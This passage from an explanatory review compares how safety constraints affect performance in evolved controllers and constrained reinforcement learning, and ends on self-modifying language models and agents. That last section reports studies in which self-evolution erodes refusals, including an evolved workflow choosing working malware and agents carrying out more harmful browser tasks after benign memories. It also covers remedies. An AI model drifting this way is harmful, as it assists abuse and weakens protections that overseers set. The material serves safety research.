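| Cartpole, 100 Hz | 5 of 5, 442 | 5 of 5, 431 | 1 of 5, 86 | 2 of 5, 188 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 3 of 5, 320 | 5 of 5, 456 | 0 of 5, 69 | 0 of 5, 13 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 4 of 5, 301 | 5 of 5, 424 | 0 of 5, 3 | 0 of 5, 13 |

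Evolution did far better than SAC at finding safe networks, even though the SAC networks had to pass only the safety part of the test. But evolution again used up to 1,000 cores, while SAC used one. A score of 5 of 5 also means that five different sizes passed once each, so we can't infer from it how reliably the search would succeed if repeated.

The quadrotor networks that failed were the smallest ones. Perhaps no network that small can fly the quadrotor safely, or perhaps the search missed one that can. Among the networks that passed, larger ones tended to have smaller verified regions. A network with 32 neurons per layer can reproduce any network with 8 if the extra neurons have zero weight, so the best large network is at least as good as the best small one. The smaller regions must therefore be due to the search. The authors' explanation is that an evolution strategy estimates the best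 direction less accurately when it has more weights to adjust.

For each method, the verified quadrotor network with the best combination of return and region size was then flown on a real drone. The plain evolved networks completed the course. The networks with the added linear controller crashed at both control rates, although they had passed verification for every size, had the highest promised returns in the table, and had outperformed plain evolution in the manufacturer's simulator. The paper attributes the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on an approximate model of the drone and couldn't adapt when the real drone behaved differently.

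An engineer who relied on the simulated results would have chosen the controller that crashed. Its verification covered simulated scenarios, and the result didn't hold for the real drone. The simulated score of 456 therefore overstates what a safe controller of this kind achieved.

### A free search with the same number of steps

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) did include a search without constraints. It started from evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), in which a population of controller networks evolves by selection, crossover and mutation while a separate network learns by gradients from the population's trials. Periodically, a copy of the separate network replaces the lowest-ranked member of the population.

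The task was to make five simulated robots walk well while keeping each motor's average torque at or below 0.4. Every algorithm trained for a million steps. One version of ERL ignored the limit, several subtracted a fixed penalty from the learner's reward, and another adjusted the penalty automatically.

Penalising the learner alone worked badly. Weak penalties usually gave high reward and high torque, and strong ones gave lower torque and poor reward. With strong penalties, violations on HalfCheetah fell and then rose between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Hu and colleagues explain that selection in the population still depended on reward alone, so the population kept filling the learner's memory with examples of high-torque walking, which gradually outweighed the penalty.

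Their own algorithm applies the constraint in both places. It ranks the population by stochastic ranking, so that low torque counts in selection, and it gives every network its own penalty weight. The results varied by robot:

- On Ant, every algorithm met the limit, including unconstrained ERL.
- On Hopper and Swimmer, only the new algorithm met it.
- On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, no algorithm met it, but the new one came closest.

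Versions with only the ranking or only the penalty weights did poorly on most robots. When a search combines evolution and learning, a safety check on only one of them may therefore fail because the other undoes its effect.

On the Ant task, constrained search seems to have outperformed unconstrained search. The new algorithm scored about 2,000 points more than unconstrained ERL, and both met the safety limit. Since the limit did not exclude ERL's best controller, the difference would have to come from better guidance during the search.

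There is good reason to doubt this. ERL with a fixed penalty weight of 0.001 did about as well as the new algorithm. If torque is on the same scale as the robots' actions, which range from −1 to 1, that penalty removes at most 0.001 points per step, or one point in a run of 1,000 steps. ERL also scored about 4,000 on Ant with a weight of 0.00001, which would remove at most 0.01 points over the same number of steps. Penalties this small are unlikely to add 2,000 points to the reward. Chance differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation. Hu and colleagues mention five test runs but don't say how many times they trained each algorithm.

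Hopper and Swimmer would be better tests of how much the limit lowers reward, because on these robots the new algorithm met the limit and the unconstrained search didn't. Hu and colleagues plot the rewards for both robots as curves but don't state the final values.

### Mutations that avoid sudden changes

*Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) uses evolution to make a learning controller safer without setting a limit on unsafe behaviour. Its method, Safety-Oriented Search, runs alongside a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. At regular intervals, it makes mutated copies of the current network and tests them. A copy can replace the original only if its return is at least as high and it scores no higher on a measure of unsafe behaviour. If no copy qualifies, the original continues training.

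The mutations are designed to avoid sudden changes in behaviour. The algorithm stores states in which the robot was unsafe and measures how strongly each weight affects the robot's actions there. It then divides the random change to each weight by that sensitivity. With a random change of 0.1, a weight with a sensitivity of 5 changes by 0.02, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 changes by 0.2. Either change alters the action by about 0.1, so no single weight can cause a sudden change in those states. A minimum sensitivity keeps the algorithm from making very large changes to weights that hardly matter there.

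When several copies qualify, the algorithm picks the one that breaks a small set of written rules least often. One rule requires the robot to turn or back away when an obstacle ahead is too close. Checking the rules exactly would take too long during training, so the algorithm estimates violations from sampled states. Estimating was at least 73.8 times faster than exact checking.

Marchesini and colleagues compared five methods on the Safety Gym benchmark, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and ran each method ten times:

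| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | High | High |
| PPO with Safety-Oriented Search | Similar to PPO | Far lower than PPO |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | Typically very low | Low |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Moderate | Often above the limit |
| Interior-point policy optimisation | Moderate | Often above the limit |

The penalised version of PPO often learned to stand still or drive in circles, which avoids collisions but earns almost no reward. Marchesini and colleagues set the constrained methods' cost limit at the level their own method reached. Safety-Oriented Search therefore showed that a much better controller existed at about the same cost, and that the penalised version's shortfall was mostly search loss. The benchmark's reputation for a harsh trade-off between return and safety may be due in good part to the search methods researchers have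 used on it.

PPO's similar returns with and without the safety search also suggest that much of its unsafe behaviour did not increase its return. But PPO may not have found the best unrestricted controller, so the results don't show that safety constraints leave the best achievable return unchanged. The safer networks also still behaved unsafely at times, so the result might not hold if no collisions were allowed.

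When Marchesini and colleagues replaced their method's sensitivity-based mutations with plain random noise, it ended with lower returns and higher costs than ordinary PPO. This contradicts their argument that the method can at worst match PPO because it keeps the original network when no copy is better. A worse copy may have replaced the original after a few lucky trials, or the trials may have used up steps that PPO would have used for learning. Both problems could affect any evolutionary safety check that estimates a candidate's cost from a handful of runs.

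### Evolved programs

A controller can also be a short program. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to write and revise Python functions that land a simulated spacecraft. In each generation, they kept the programs with the highest average reward over ten landings and prompted the model to improve or combine them. In the best search strategy, the prompt also described how earlier programs had failed.

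With about 45 calls to the language model, this strategy averaged a reward of 66.6 and landed successfully in 40% of attempts. Two simpler strategies averaged 9.1 and 6.2, with success rates of 22% and 16%. A longer run with about 200 calls produced a 59-line program that averaged 143.6 and landed successfully in 70% of attempts. After about the same number of simulated steps, PPO averaged 214 and landed successfully in 60% of attempts.

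Guo and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that the program is more reliable on safety-critical measures. A landing counts as successful if its reward is at least 200, so a gentle landing that wastes fuel may count as a failure. If the success rates, like the rewards during the search, come from ten landings, 70% and 60% differ by only one landing.

The averages also suggest that the program's failures were severe. If 70% of its landings scored at least 200, they contributed at least 140 points to the average of 143.6, so the remaining 30% contributed at most 3.6 points and averaged 12 or less. PPO's failures may have been much milder. If its successful landings averaged 250, for example, its failures would have averaged 160. Guo and colleagues note that evolved programs tend either to succeed clearly or to fail completely.

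Guo and colleagues searched without a safety constraint, so their results don't show how a safety check would affect performance. The main safety advantage of their approach is that an engineer can read the program's 59 lines of code and see, for example, at what height it fires the engine to brake. A safety check could use that code directly, although they didn't verify any of their programs.

### Where a strict check can begin

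Rejecting candidates that fail the safety check requires at least one that passes. *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (Diouane, Lucchi and Patil, 2022) starts from such a candidate and gives every failing one the worst possible score. The search moves to a new candidate only if it passes and improves the score by a margin that depends on the step size. Otherwise the search keeps the current candidate and takes a smaller step next time.

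Because trials are noisy, the check includes a tolerance proportional to the step size. If the tolerance is half the step size, then at a step size of 0.2 a candidate passes if its estimated violation is at most 0.1. The theory assumes that the estimate is off by at most 0.1 too, so the true violation can be as high as 0.2. Both limits shrink toward zero with the step size, so the check becomes stricter as the search converges.

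Diouane and colleagues report higher returns than common baselines on standard reinforcement learning tasks. They also prove that the method is "globally convergent", which means that from any permitted starting point, the search approaches a point where no small permitted change would noticeably improve the score. That point may not be the best safe controller. In the earlier example of two hills with peaks of 5 and 9, the lower peak satisfies this condition, so the guarantee allows a search loss of 4.

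Minimal criteria novelty search relies on a check even more heavily. Only candidates that meet a minimum criterion can become parents, and among those the algorithm selects for behaviour that differs most from earlier behaviour, regardless of fitness. For example, a robot might have to reach a goal in a maze with a gap in the outer wall. A search for novelty alone could use its whole budget on robots that leave through the gap and travel in new directions outside. A criterion that rejects any robot outside the maze would keep the search inside, where the goal is. A constraint can therefore help a search find a controller that an unconstrained search would miss within the same budget, for the same reason that the forbidden slope helps in the 100-bit example.

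If the criterion is so strict that no robot in the first generation meets it, all the robots receive the same score and selection can only choose parents at random. The search may then never find a robot that passes. A progressive version avoids this by starting with an easy criterion and making it stricter as the population improves.

Curr-ES similarly makes its check stricter by adding starting states instead of demanding a higher score. It begins inside a region that a simple controller can already handle, because if the first region contained a state from which no controller could stay safe, such as a cart moving at full speed toward the end of its rail, every network would eventually fail verification.

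The size of each later step also affects how far the region can grow. Suppose the region could safely grow by 30% along one axis, but the algorithm tries 50% at once. Verification fails, so the algorithm fixes that axis at its original length and never tries 30%. Smaller steps would reach 30% but require more rounds of training and verification.

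## Experiments in reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Experiments in reinforcement learning have compared the same algorithm on the same robot with and without a safety limit, which most experiments with evolved controllers did not do. The results are relevant to evolution because the amount by which a safety limit lowers the best achievable performance doesn't depend on the search method, as long as both methods choose among the same networks under the same limit.

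Search losses can differ a lot between reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. A reinforcement learner usually trains a single network. After each batch of trials, it uses the recorded actions to estimate which small change to the weights would raise the return, then makes that change. It can't keep a safe network and a fast unsafe one side by side, as a population can, and it has no crossover. But it learns from individual actions, while a simple evolutionary search uses only each network's total score. A limit that traps one kind of search at a poor solution may therefore not affect the other the same way.

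Most of the experiments below limit the average cost per episode, as in a constrained Markov decision process. With a limit of 25, a controller can spend an average of 25 steps per episode in a forbidden area and still count as safe. The performance loss could be larger if no violations were allowed.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method subtracts λ points for each unit of cost and adjusts λ as training proceeds. Researchers often combine it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a learning algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the network's behaviour. PPO-Lagrangian repeats four steps:

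1. Run the current controller for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. For each action, estimate how much more reward and how much more cost it led to than the controller's usual behaviour in that state.
3. Make the action more likely if its extra reward exceeds λ times its extra cost, and less likely otherwise.
4. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit. Lower it, but never below zero, if the cost was below the limit.

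An action that adds 2 points of reward and 0.5 units of cost becomes more likely as long as λ is below 4.

The penalty weight λ reacts late to changes in cost. Suppose the limit is 25, λ starts at zero, and each batch changes λ by 0.05 times the difference between the cost and the limit. At a cost of 45, λ rises by 1 per batch and reaches 4 after four batches. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls by only 0.25 per batch and needs 16 batches to return to zero. The controller therefore breaks the limit with little penalty at first, and later avoids costs that the limit would allow. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) attribute the swings between unsafe and overly cautious behaviour that Lagrangian methods often show to this lag. An evolution strategy such as SMC-ES could have the same problem, since it also adjusts its penalty weights based on the violations it has just observed.

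### Enforcing the limit at every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) applies the cost limit directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty. It looks for the change to the network with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and does not alter the controller's behaviour too much. The behaviour must stay similar because the predictions come from the old controller's trials and are reliable only for similar controllers.

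For example, suppose CPO is adjusting a single weight, and each unit of increase raises the reward and adds 10 to the cost. The cost limit is 25, and one update can move the weight by at most 1 unit. If the cost is 20, CPO increases the weight by 0.5. If the cost is 30, CPO decreases the weight by 0.5, the smallest move that meets the limit. If the cost is 40, no permitted move can meet the limit, so CPO decreases the weight by the full unit, regardless of the effect on reward. In each case, CPO then checks the proposed move against the recorded trials and shortens it if necessary.

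*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) identifies three sources of error in this procedure. The trials are a limited sample, the algorithm replaces curved functions with simple approximations, and it only approximates the inverse of a matrix that has a row and a column for every weight in the network. These errors can make an update break the limit, and CPO then needs further updates to recover. CPO's theory caps the possible violation, but the cap contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the guaranteed maximum can be far above the limit.

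### What Safety Gym measured in 2019

The best-known comparison of constrained and unconstrained learning used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A simple wheeled or four-legged robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and each step in which it touches something forbidden counts as one safety violation. The obstacles include marked danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise one safe route.

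The benchmark's developers trained five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three random seeds for each. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, an older method that CPO builds on), ignored cost. The developers divided every result by unconstrained PPO's result and averaged over the tasks. "Excess cost" is how much the final controller's cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training | Return given up |
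|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 76% of PPO's |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 70% of TRPO's |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 28% of TRPO's |

The Lagrangian versions came close to meeting the limit and lost 70% to 76% of the return. CPO lost less, but its controllers still had 59% of PPO's excess cost, so its result does not show how much meeting the limit reduces return.

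These percentages compare two searches, so they include search loss. Comparison with a trivial controller suggests that this loss was large. Suppose a robot used PPO's controller in a randomly chosen 24% of episodes and stood still in the rest. It would earn about 24% of PPO's return and incur about 24% of its cost. PPO-Lagrangian did no better on average, with 24% of the return and 25% of the cost.

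The match is only approximate. The cost figure covers the whole of training, the averages hide differences between tasks, and a robot that stands still can be hit by a moving object. But a controller that steers around obstacles ought to beat one that mostly refuses to move, so the 76% is only weak evidence that the tasks require such a sacrifice. The evolutionary safety search of Marchesini and colleagues also suggests that they don't, since it kept nearly all of PPO's return on this benchmark with a far lower safety cost.

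### Better algorithms under the same limit

Suppose two algorithms work on the same task under the same limit. If one finds a controller within the limit that scores 1,000, then S, the best safe score, is at least 1,000. If the other reaches only 600, its search loss is at least 400. Comparing the two scores therefore gives a lower bound on search loss even when S is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues provide several such comparisons. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, solves CPO's update problem in two stages. First it ignores the network and calculates the best new probability for each action directly. The new probability is proportional to

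old probability × exp((extra reward − λ × extra cost) / T)

The constant T controls how strongly the algorithm prefers the better actions. Suppose a robot is equally likely to run or walk. Running has an extra reward of 1 and an extra cost of 1, while walking has −1 for both. With T = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the probability of running rises to 66%. With λ = 2, it falls to 21%. In the second stage, FOCOPS trains the network to imitate these probabilities as closely as possible. This avoids CPO's simplified functions and matrix inverse, but not its sampling error.

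They tested the algorithms on six simulated robots that had to walk under a speed limit. The limit was half the speed that an unconstrained PPO controller had reached after a million training samples. These are the average returns over ten random seeds:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,291 | 1,406 | 1,830 | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,141 | 1,471 | 1,612 | 29% |
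| Hopper | 1,434 | 1,167 | 1,953 | 40% |
| Humanoid | 471 | 3,953 | 4,530 | 90% |
| Swimmer | 30 | 20 | 32 | 36% |
| Walker2d | 2,074 | 1,040 | 2,486 | 58% |

All three algorithms stayed within the limit on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. FOCOPS exceeded it by 0.2% on HalfCheetah and by 3% on Swimmer, where PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded it slightly. On Humanoid, search loss accounted for at least 4,059 points of PPO-Lagrangian's shortfall. An engineer who had tried only PPO-Lagrangian might have concluded that this kind of robot cannot walk well at half speed.

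### The 2026 results

Belouadah and colleagues compared their algorithm, CSPO, with 11 others on a newer benchmark, presented in *Safety-Gymnasium* by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023). CSPO adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian that acts only while the controller is over the limit. The size of the correction depends on how steeply the cost responds to the weights. If a controller is 10 units over the limit and the cost falls by 5 for each unit of movement in the weights, the weights have to move 2 units. If the cost falls by 50, they have to move only 0.2. CSPO aims for a chosen fraction of that distance, so it makes smaller corrections where the cost responds strongly and a large correction would overshoot.

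The correction disappears once the controller meets the limit, so it doesn't change which permitted controller is best. If CSPO finds a better permitted controller than PPO-Lagrangian, it has reduced the search loss.

The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian and a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts λ with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. Each entry gives the average return, followed by the average cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25 throughout.

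| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID-adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) |
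| Point robot, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Car, buttons | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) |

Belouadah and colleagues didn't train an unconstrained version, so their results don't show what percentage of return the limit takes away. They do show that return depends on the algorithm. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 64% below CSPO's, although both met the limit. CSPO used less than a third of what the limit allowed there, so the limit probably didn't keep its return from rising further.

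The methods in the two right-hand columns differ mainly in how they update λ, yet the PID version's return was 2.6 times the other's on Hopper and less than a third of the other's on the point robot's goal task. Higher cost didn't reliably come with higher return. On the car's goal task, FOCOPS had a higher cost (31) and a lower return (20.8) than CSPO.

FOCOPS outscored CSPO on HalfCheetah, reaching 2,871 within the limit, so CSPO had a search loss of at least 30% there. This contradicts *CSPO*'s claim that the algorithm consistently achieves the best returns on the walking tasks. CSPO had a tuning advantage, because Belouadah and colleagues chose its correction strength separately for the walking and navigation tasks.

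The rankings also change between laboratories. In the 2020 experiments, FOCOPS scored almost ten times as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid. In the 2026 experiments, FOCOPS scored 5,296 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 6,415, with both slightly over the limit. The limits and training settings differed, so we can't compare scores across years, but a reversal this large suggests that implementation matters as much as the algorithm's design. A measured search loss therefore applies only to the implementation and settings tested.

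Curcio and colleagues evolved networks that met speed limits on the same robots, which provides a further check on S. The similar scores suggest that the two sets of experiments used the same rewards. If they did, the evolved networks' guaranteed minimum returns of 2,956 on HalfCheetah and 158 on Swimmer beat the average of every method in the 2026 comparison, while their guaranteed minimums on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper were 3% to 7% below CSPO's averages. Reducing the permitted cost from 25 to zero would then lower the best achievable return only slightly on these robots.

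### How the loss varies with the task and the limit

The coin-tossing controller also puts an upper bound on the optimum loss. Suppose a robot earns a bonus for staying upright, so standing still scores 1,000 points at no cost, and the best unrestricted controller scores 5,000 at a cost of 200. With a cost limit of 100, the robot can use the unrestricted controller in half of its episodes and stand still in the others. It then averages 3,000 points, so S is at least 3,000 and the optimum loss is at most 2,000. In general, if the limit is a fraction p of the unrestricted controller's cost, the optimum loss is at most (1 − p) times the difference between the unrestricted score and the score for standing still.

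Like the earlier coin toss between two controllers, this argument works only for limits on average cost and for controllers that can randomise.

Within that bound, the loss depends on whether the robot can earn its reward without incurring cost. A low speed limit must reduce the return of a robot that earns points for speed. Zhang and colleagues also trained FOCOPS with limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained cost, and it learned to meet all three. They plot the returns as curves without giving final values, so we can't calculate how quickly the loss grew as the limit tightened.

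For another task they used, geometry gives a rough estimate of the optimum loss. A robot earns the most by running around a circle with a radius of 10, but it is supposed to stay inside a vertical strip that extends 3 units to either side of the centre. The reward at each step is

(speed around the centre × distance from the centre) / (1 + distance from the circle)

A robot that runs around the full circle at speed v earns 10v per step. The task's diagram shows the best safe path as the parts of the circle inside the strip, joined by the strip's straight edges. At the same speed, a robot on this path earns 10v per step on the short arcs but only about 0.4v to 3v on the edges. It averages about 3v over a lap, so it loses about 70% of the return. In the experiment, the best permitted policy lost somewhat less than this, because a slightly different path inside the strip might earn a little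 more and the limit allowed 50 steps outside the strip per episode.

A task with a large optimum loss can also have a large search loss, with weak algorithms scoring far below the best safe score. On the four-legged Ant robot task, all three algorithms had average costs within about 1% of the limit, but FOCOPS scored 966, PPO-Lagrangian 637 and CPO 391.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite case in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. On a navigation task with a four-legged robot, they set the cost limit close to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. TRPO's own controller nearly met this limit, so the constraint should have lowered the return very little. Some of the constrained algorithms still performed much worse than TRPO, and almost all of that shortfall must have been search loss.

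### Loose limits first, strict limits later

Xu and colleagues argue that a strict limit does the most harm early in training. A robot that avoids obstacles from the start may settle for a long detour. If it first learns the direct route and then how to avoid the obstacles along it, it may end with a shorter safe path. Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, modifies CPO to follow this order.

ESB-CPO adds a term to CPO's prediction of an update's cost, covering states that the robot reaches after using up its cost allowance for the episode. If the update would make the robot avoid these states, the term lowers the predicted cost, and the algorithm can use the difference to pursue more reward elsewhere. If the update would lead the robot into more of them, the term raises the predicted cost. The algorithm therefore loosens the limit mainly for updates that move away from danger, rather than simply raising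 it at the start.

The weight of this term shrinks during training as a factor α falls from nearly 1 to 0. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 30, which is 20% over the limit. With α = 0.9, the extra term is about 1.8 times the future cost that the algorithm predicts from that state. With α = 0.1, it is about 0.02 times that cost, and the algorithm behaves almost like ordinary CPO.

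Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with CPO, two other constrained algorithms and unconstrained TRPO on four tasks. In one task, a simulated drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. ESB-CPO's return and cost were close to TRPO's at first, and the cost then fell gradually to the limit. They report that ESB-CPO achieved a higher final return than the other constrained algorithms on most tasks and at least matched the best of them on the rest.

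The comparison with CPO resembles the one between the tightening and constant-check arms, because ESB-CPO without its extra terms is CPO. ESB-CPO earned a significantly higher return on the drone task and on one where a car pushes a box. It also had slightly higher costs than CPO, and Xu and colleagues say that on some tasks it ended only "very close" to the limit. Some of the gain in return may therefore have come from the extra cost. The Lagrange multiplier, which estimates how much return one more unit of cost adds, would help separate this effect from that of better search. If one more unit adds 3 points of return and ESB-CPO ends 2 units higher, then about 6 points of its advantage come from the extra cost and the rest from better search. Xu and colleagues show the returns only as curves, so this correction isn't possible with their published results.

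Belouadah and colleagues found related evidence when they varied the starting value of λ. When CSPO started with λ = 0.1, it was cautious early on, earned lower returns and left part of its cost allowance unused for a long time. Starting values between 0.001 and 0.05 led to similar final returns. The allowance was the same in every run, so the early penalty must have affected the search. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both high and low starting values, and low ones could cause long periods of violations.

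Neither experiment supports starting with loose constraints where violations do real damage. Even the methods that end within the limit exceed it repeatedly during training. After exceeding the limit on Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian took an average of about 21 batches of 20,000 steps to get back within it, and CSPO took about 2. Either delay could be far too long on a physical robot.

### Training with a filter

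A safety filter can enforce the rule from the first trial, but it may block useful actions. In drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, adding the filter only after training lowered the return, and training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss.

Training with the filter can help a controller avoid getting stuck, as an invented example shows. A robot has to reach a goal directly behind a wide pillar, and its controller always proposes to drive straight at the goal. At the edge of the pillar, the filter replaces each proposal with the nearest safe action, which is to stop, so the robot stays there forever. Control engineers call this an undesirable equilibrium. If the engineer adds the filter only after training, the controller has not learned to handle this situation. A controller that trains with the filter receives no reward while it stands still, so training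 favors driving around the pillar. The best score possible with the filter is the same in both cases, so training with the filter has reduced the search loss.

Training can't remove every loss that a cautious filter causes. Suppose the robot is 0.6 m wide and the shortest route passes through a 1 m gap. A filter that requires a margin of 0.3 m on each side blocks this route, because the robot would need 1.2 m. The controller can learn the best detour, but it can't learn to go through the gap. That part of the shortfall is false-rejection loss, and only a change to the filter can reduce it. If a margin of 0.15 m is safe, a filter adjusted to that margin would require only 0.9 m and let the robot through.

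Joint training, as in *FAITH*, makes such a change possible because the filter learns along with the controller. It could in principle reduce both losses at once by teaching the controller to avoid getting stuck and the filter to stop blocking safe actions. But a higher return after joint training doesn't show that the filter has become more accurate. The filter might have reduced the margin to 0.05 m, which lets the robot through the gap but leaves it too close to the wall to slip without hitting it.

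## Experiments on language models and agents that modify themselves

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. An agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers use the term "self-evolution" for two ways a model or agent can change itself. In self-training, the model sets itself problems, tries to solve them and updates its weights based on the results. In self-editing, the weights stay fixed, but the agent rewrites its instructions, its notes on earlier tasks or its tools.

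*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes self-modification in AI systems as variation, selection and inheritance, and compares safety checks on proposed changes with constraint handling in evolutionary optimisation. The comparison is loose because most of these systems keep one current version instead of a population, and self-training usually follows gradients instead of random mutations. Experiments on these systems are therefore only indirect evidence about evolutionary search.

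These experiments also measure performance and safety on different tasks. Performance is usually a score on maths or coding problems, and safety is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses. Nothing prevents one system from solving every maths problem and refusing every request for malware, whereas a speed limit directly restricts a robot that earns reward for speed. Safety constraints should therefore barely lower the best achievable score, unless the network is too small to do both. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, likewise trace unsafe drift to selection that leaves out relevant constraints, and do not claim that usefulness and safety are necessarily opposed.

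### What free self-modification does to refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after several kinds of unconstrained self-modification and tried a simple remedy for each. They call a harmful, unintended change "misevolution". The first two rows below show refusals of requests for harmful code, and the third shows the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

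| What changed | Before | After | After the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Tell the agent to treat memories as references, not rules |
| Sequence of working steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | Add a safety instruction to one step |
| Model weights | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Train on safety data afterwards |

The experiment in the second row most resembles the searches in earlier sections. An algorithm called AFlow tried different sequences of steps for 20 rounds, and Shao and colleagues kept the sequence that solved the most coding problems. That sequence generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed one. For one malicious request, it chose working malware over a harmless mock-up. Choosing detailed answers may well help with ordinary coding, but the sequence could also have screened out malicious requests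 first, so the coding score did not depend on the unsafe behaviour.

None of the three remedies restored safety to its original level where self-modification had lowered it. The main results for the remedies cover only safety, so they don't show how much a stronger remedy would have lowered coding performance.

Agents can become less likely to refuse harmful tasks after learning only from harmless ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven different models collect memories from benign tasks only. With these memories, an agent based on GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful browser tasks, up from 37% without them. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the longer prompt was not the cause. The memories recorded how to finish tasks, not when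 to decline them. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also refused some harmless requests.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out when training for correct answers should leave safety unchanged. The training score gives 1 point for each correct answer and subtracts β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. In their simplified theory, a model picks one of several response patterns, each with a fixed chance g of success and a fixed chance of being safe. Maximising the score multiplies each pattern's original probability by exp(g/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If success and safety are statistically independent, average safety stays the same.

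Suppose 90% of a model's responses are safe and half of the safe ones succeed. If half of the unsafe ones succeed too, training leaves the safe share at 90%. If all of the unsafe ones succeed, the safe share falls to 86% with β = 1 and to 82% with β = 0.1.

Cho and colleagues report that models trained this way on maths or code kept or improved their safety on five collections of harmful prompts. Safety therefore need not decline, but it did in the self-training runs of Shao and colleagues. One possible reason for the decline is that a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, whereas the theory treats each prompt separately. Training on coding problems can therefore change how the network answers a request for malware, even if that request never appears in training.

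### Holding refusal features in place

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, compared free self-training with two kinds of constraint. They started from three small models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights each, and trained each one for 500 steps. They used two algorithms. EVOL-RL generates several answers to each problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. Absolute Zero has the model alternate between setting tasks and solving them. Free training with EVOL-RL lowered the refusal of harmful requests by about 23 to 29 percentage points:

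| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.22% | 72.13% |

The first constraint penalised unsafe outputs during training, using scores from a separate network called a safety reward model. Refusals declined less than without it, but capability also improved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the safety signal interfered with learning the tasks. A different weight on that signal might have given a better result, but they tested different weights only for the second constraint.

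That second constraint, circuit anchoring, acts on the model's internal activity:

1. An auxiliary network called a transcoder translates the activity in each layer into a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment.
2. For each feature, the researchers multiply its activity by the rate at which that activity raises the log probability of a refusal. They keep the features that score highly on all three of their collections of harmful prompts. This "safety circuit" contains 1.2% to 1.8% of the features.
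3. During self-training, a penalty with weight λ discourages changes in the activity of these features. The others can change freely.

To test whether the chosen features matter, Liu and colleagues switched them off in the Llama model. Refusals fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

With anchoring, refusals stayed above 95% throughout, and Liu and colleagues say that the capability gains matched those of free training. They plot most capability scores as curves but give numbers for two further runs, one with a larger model and one with ten times as many steps:

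| Run | Refusal, free | Refusal, anchored | Capability, free | Capability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
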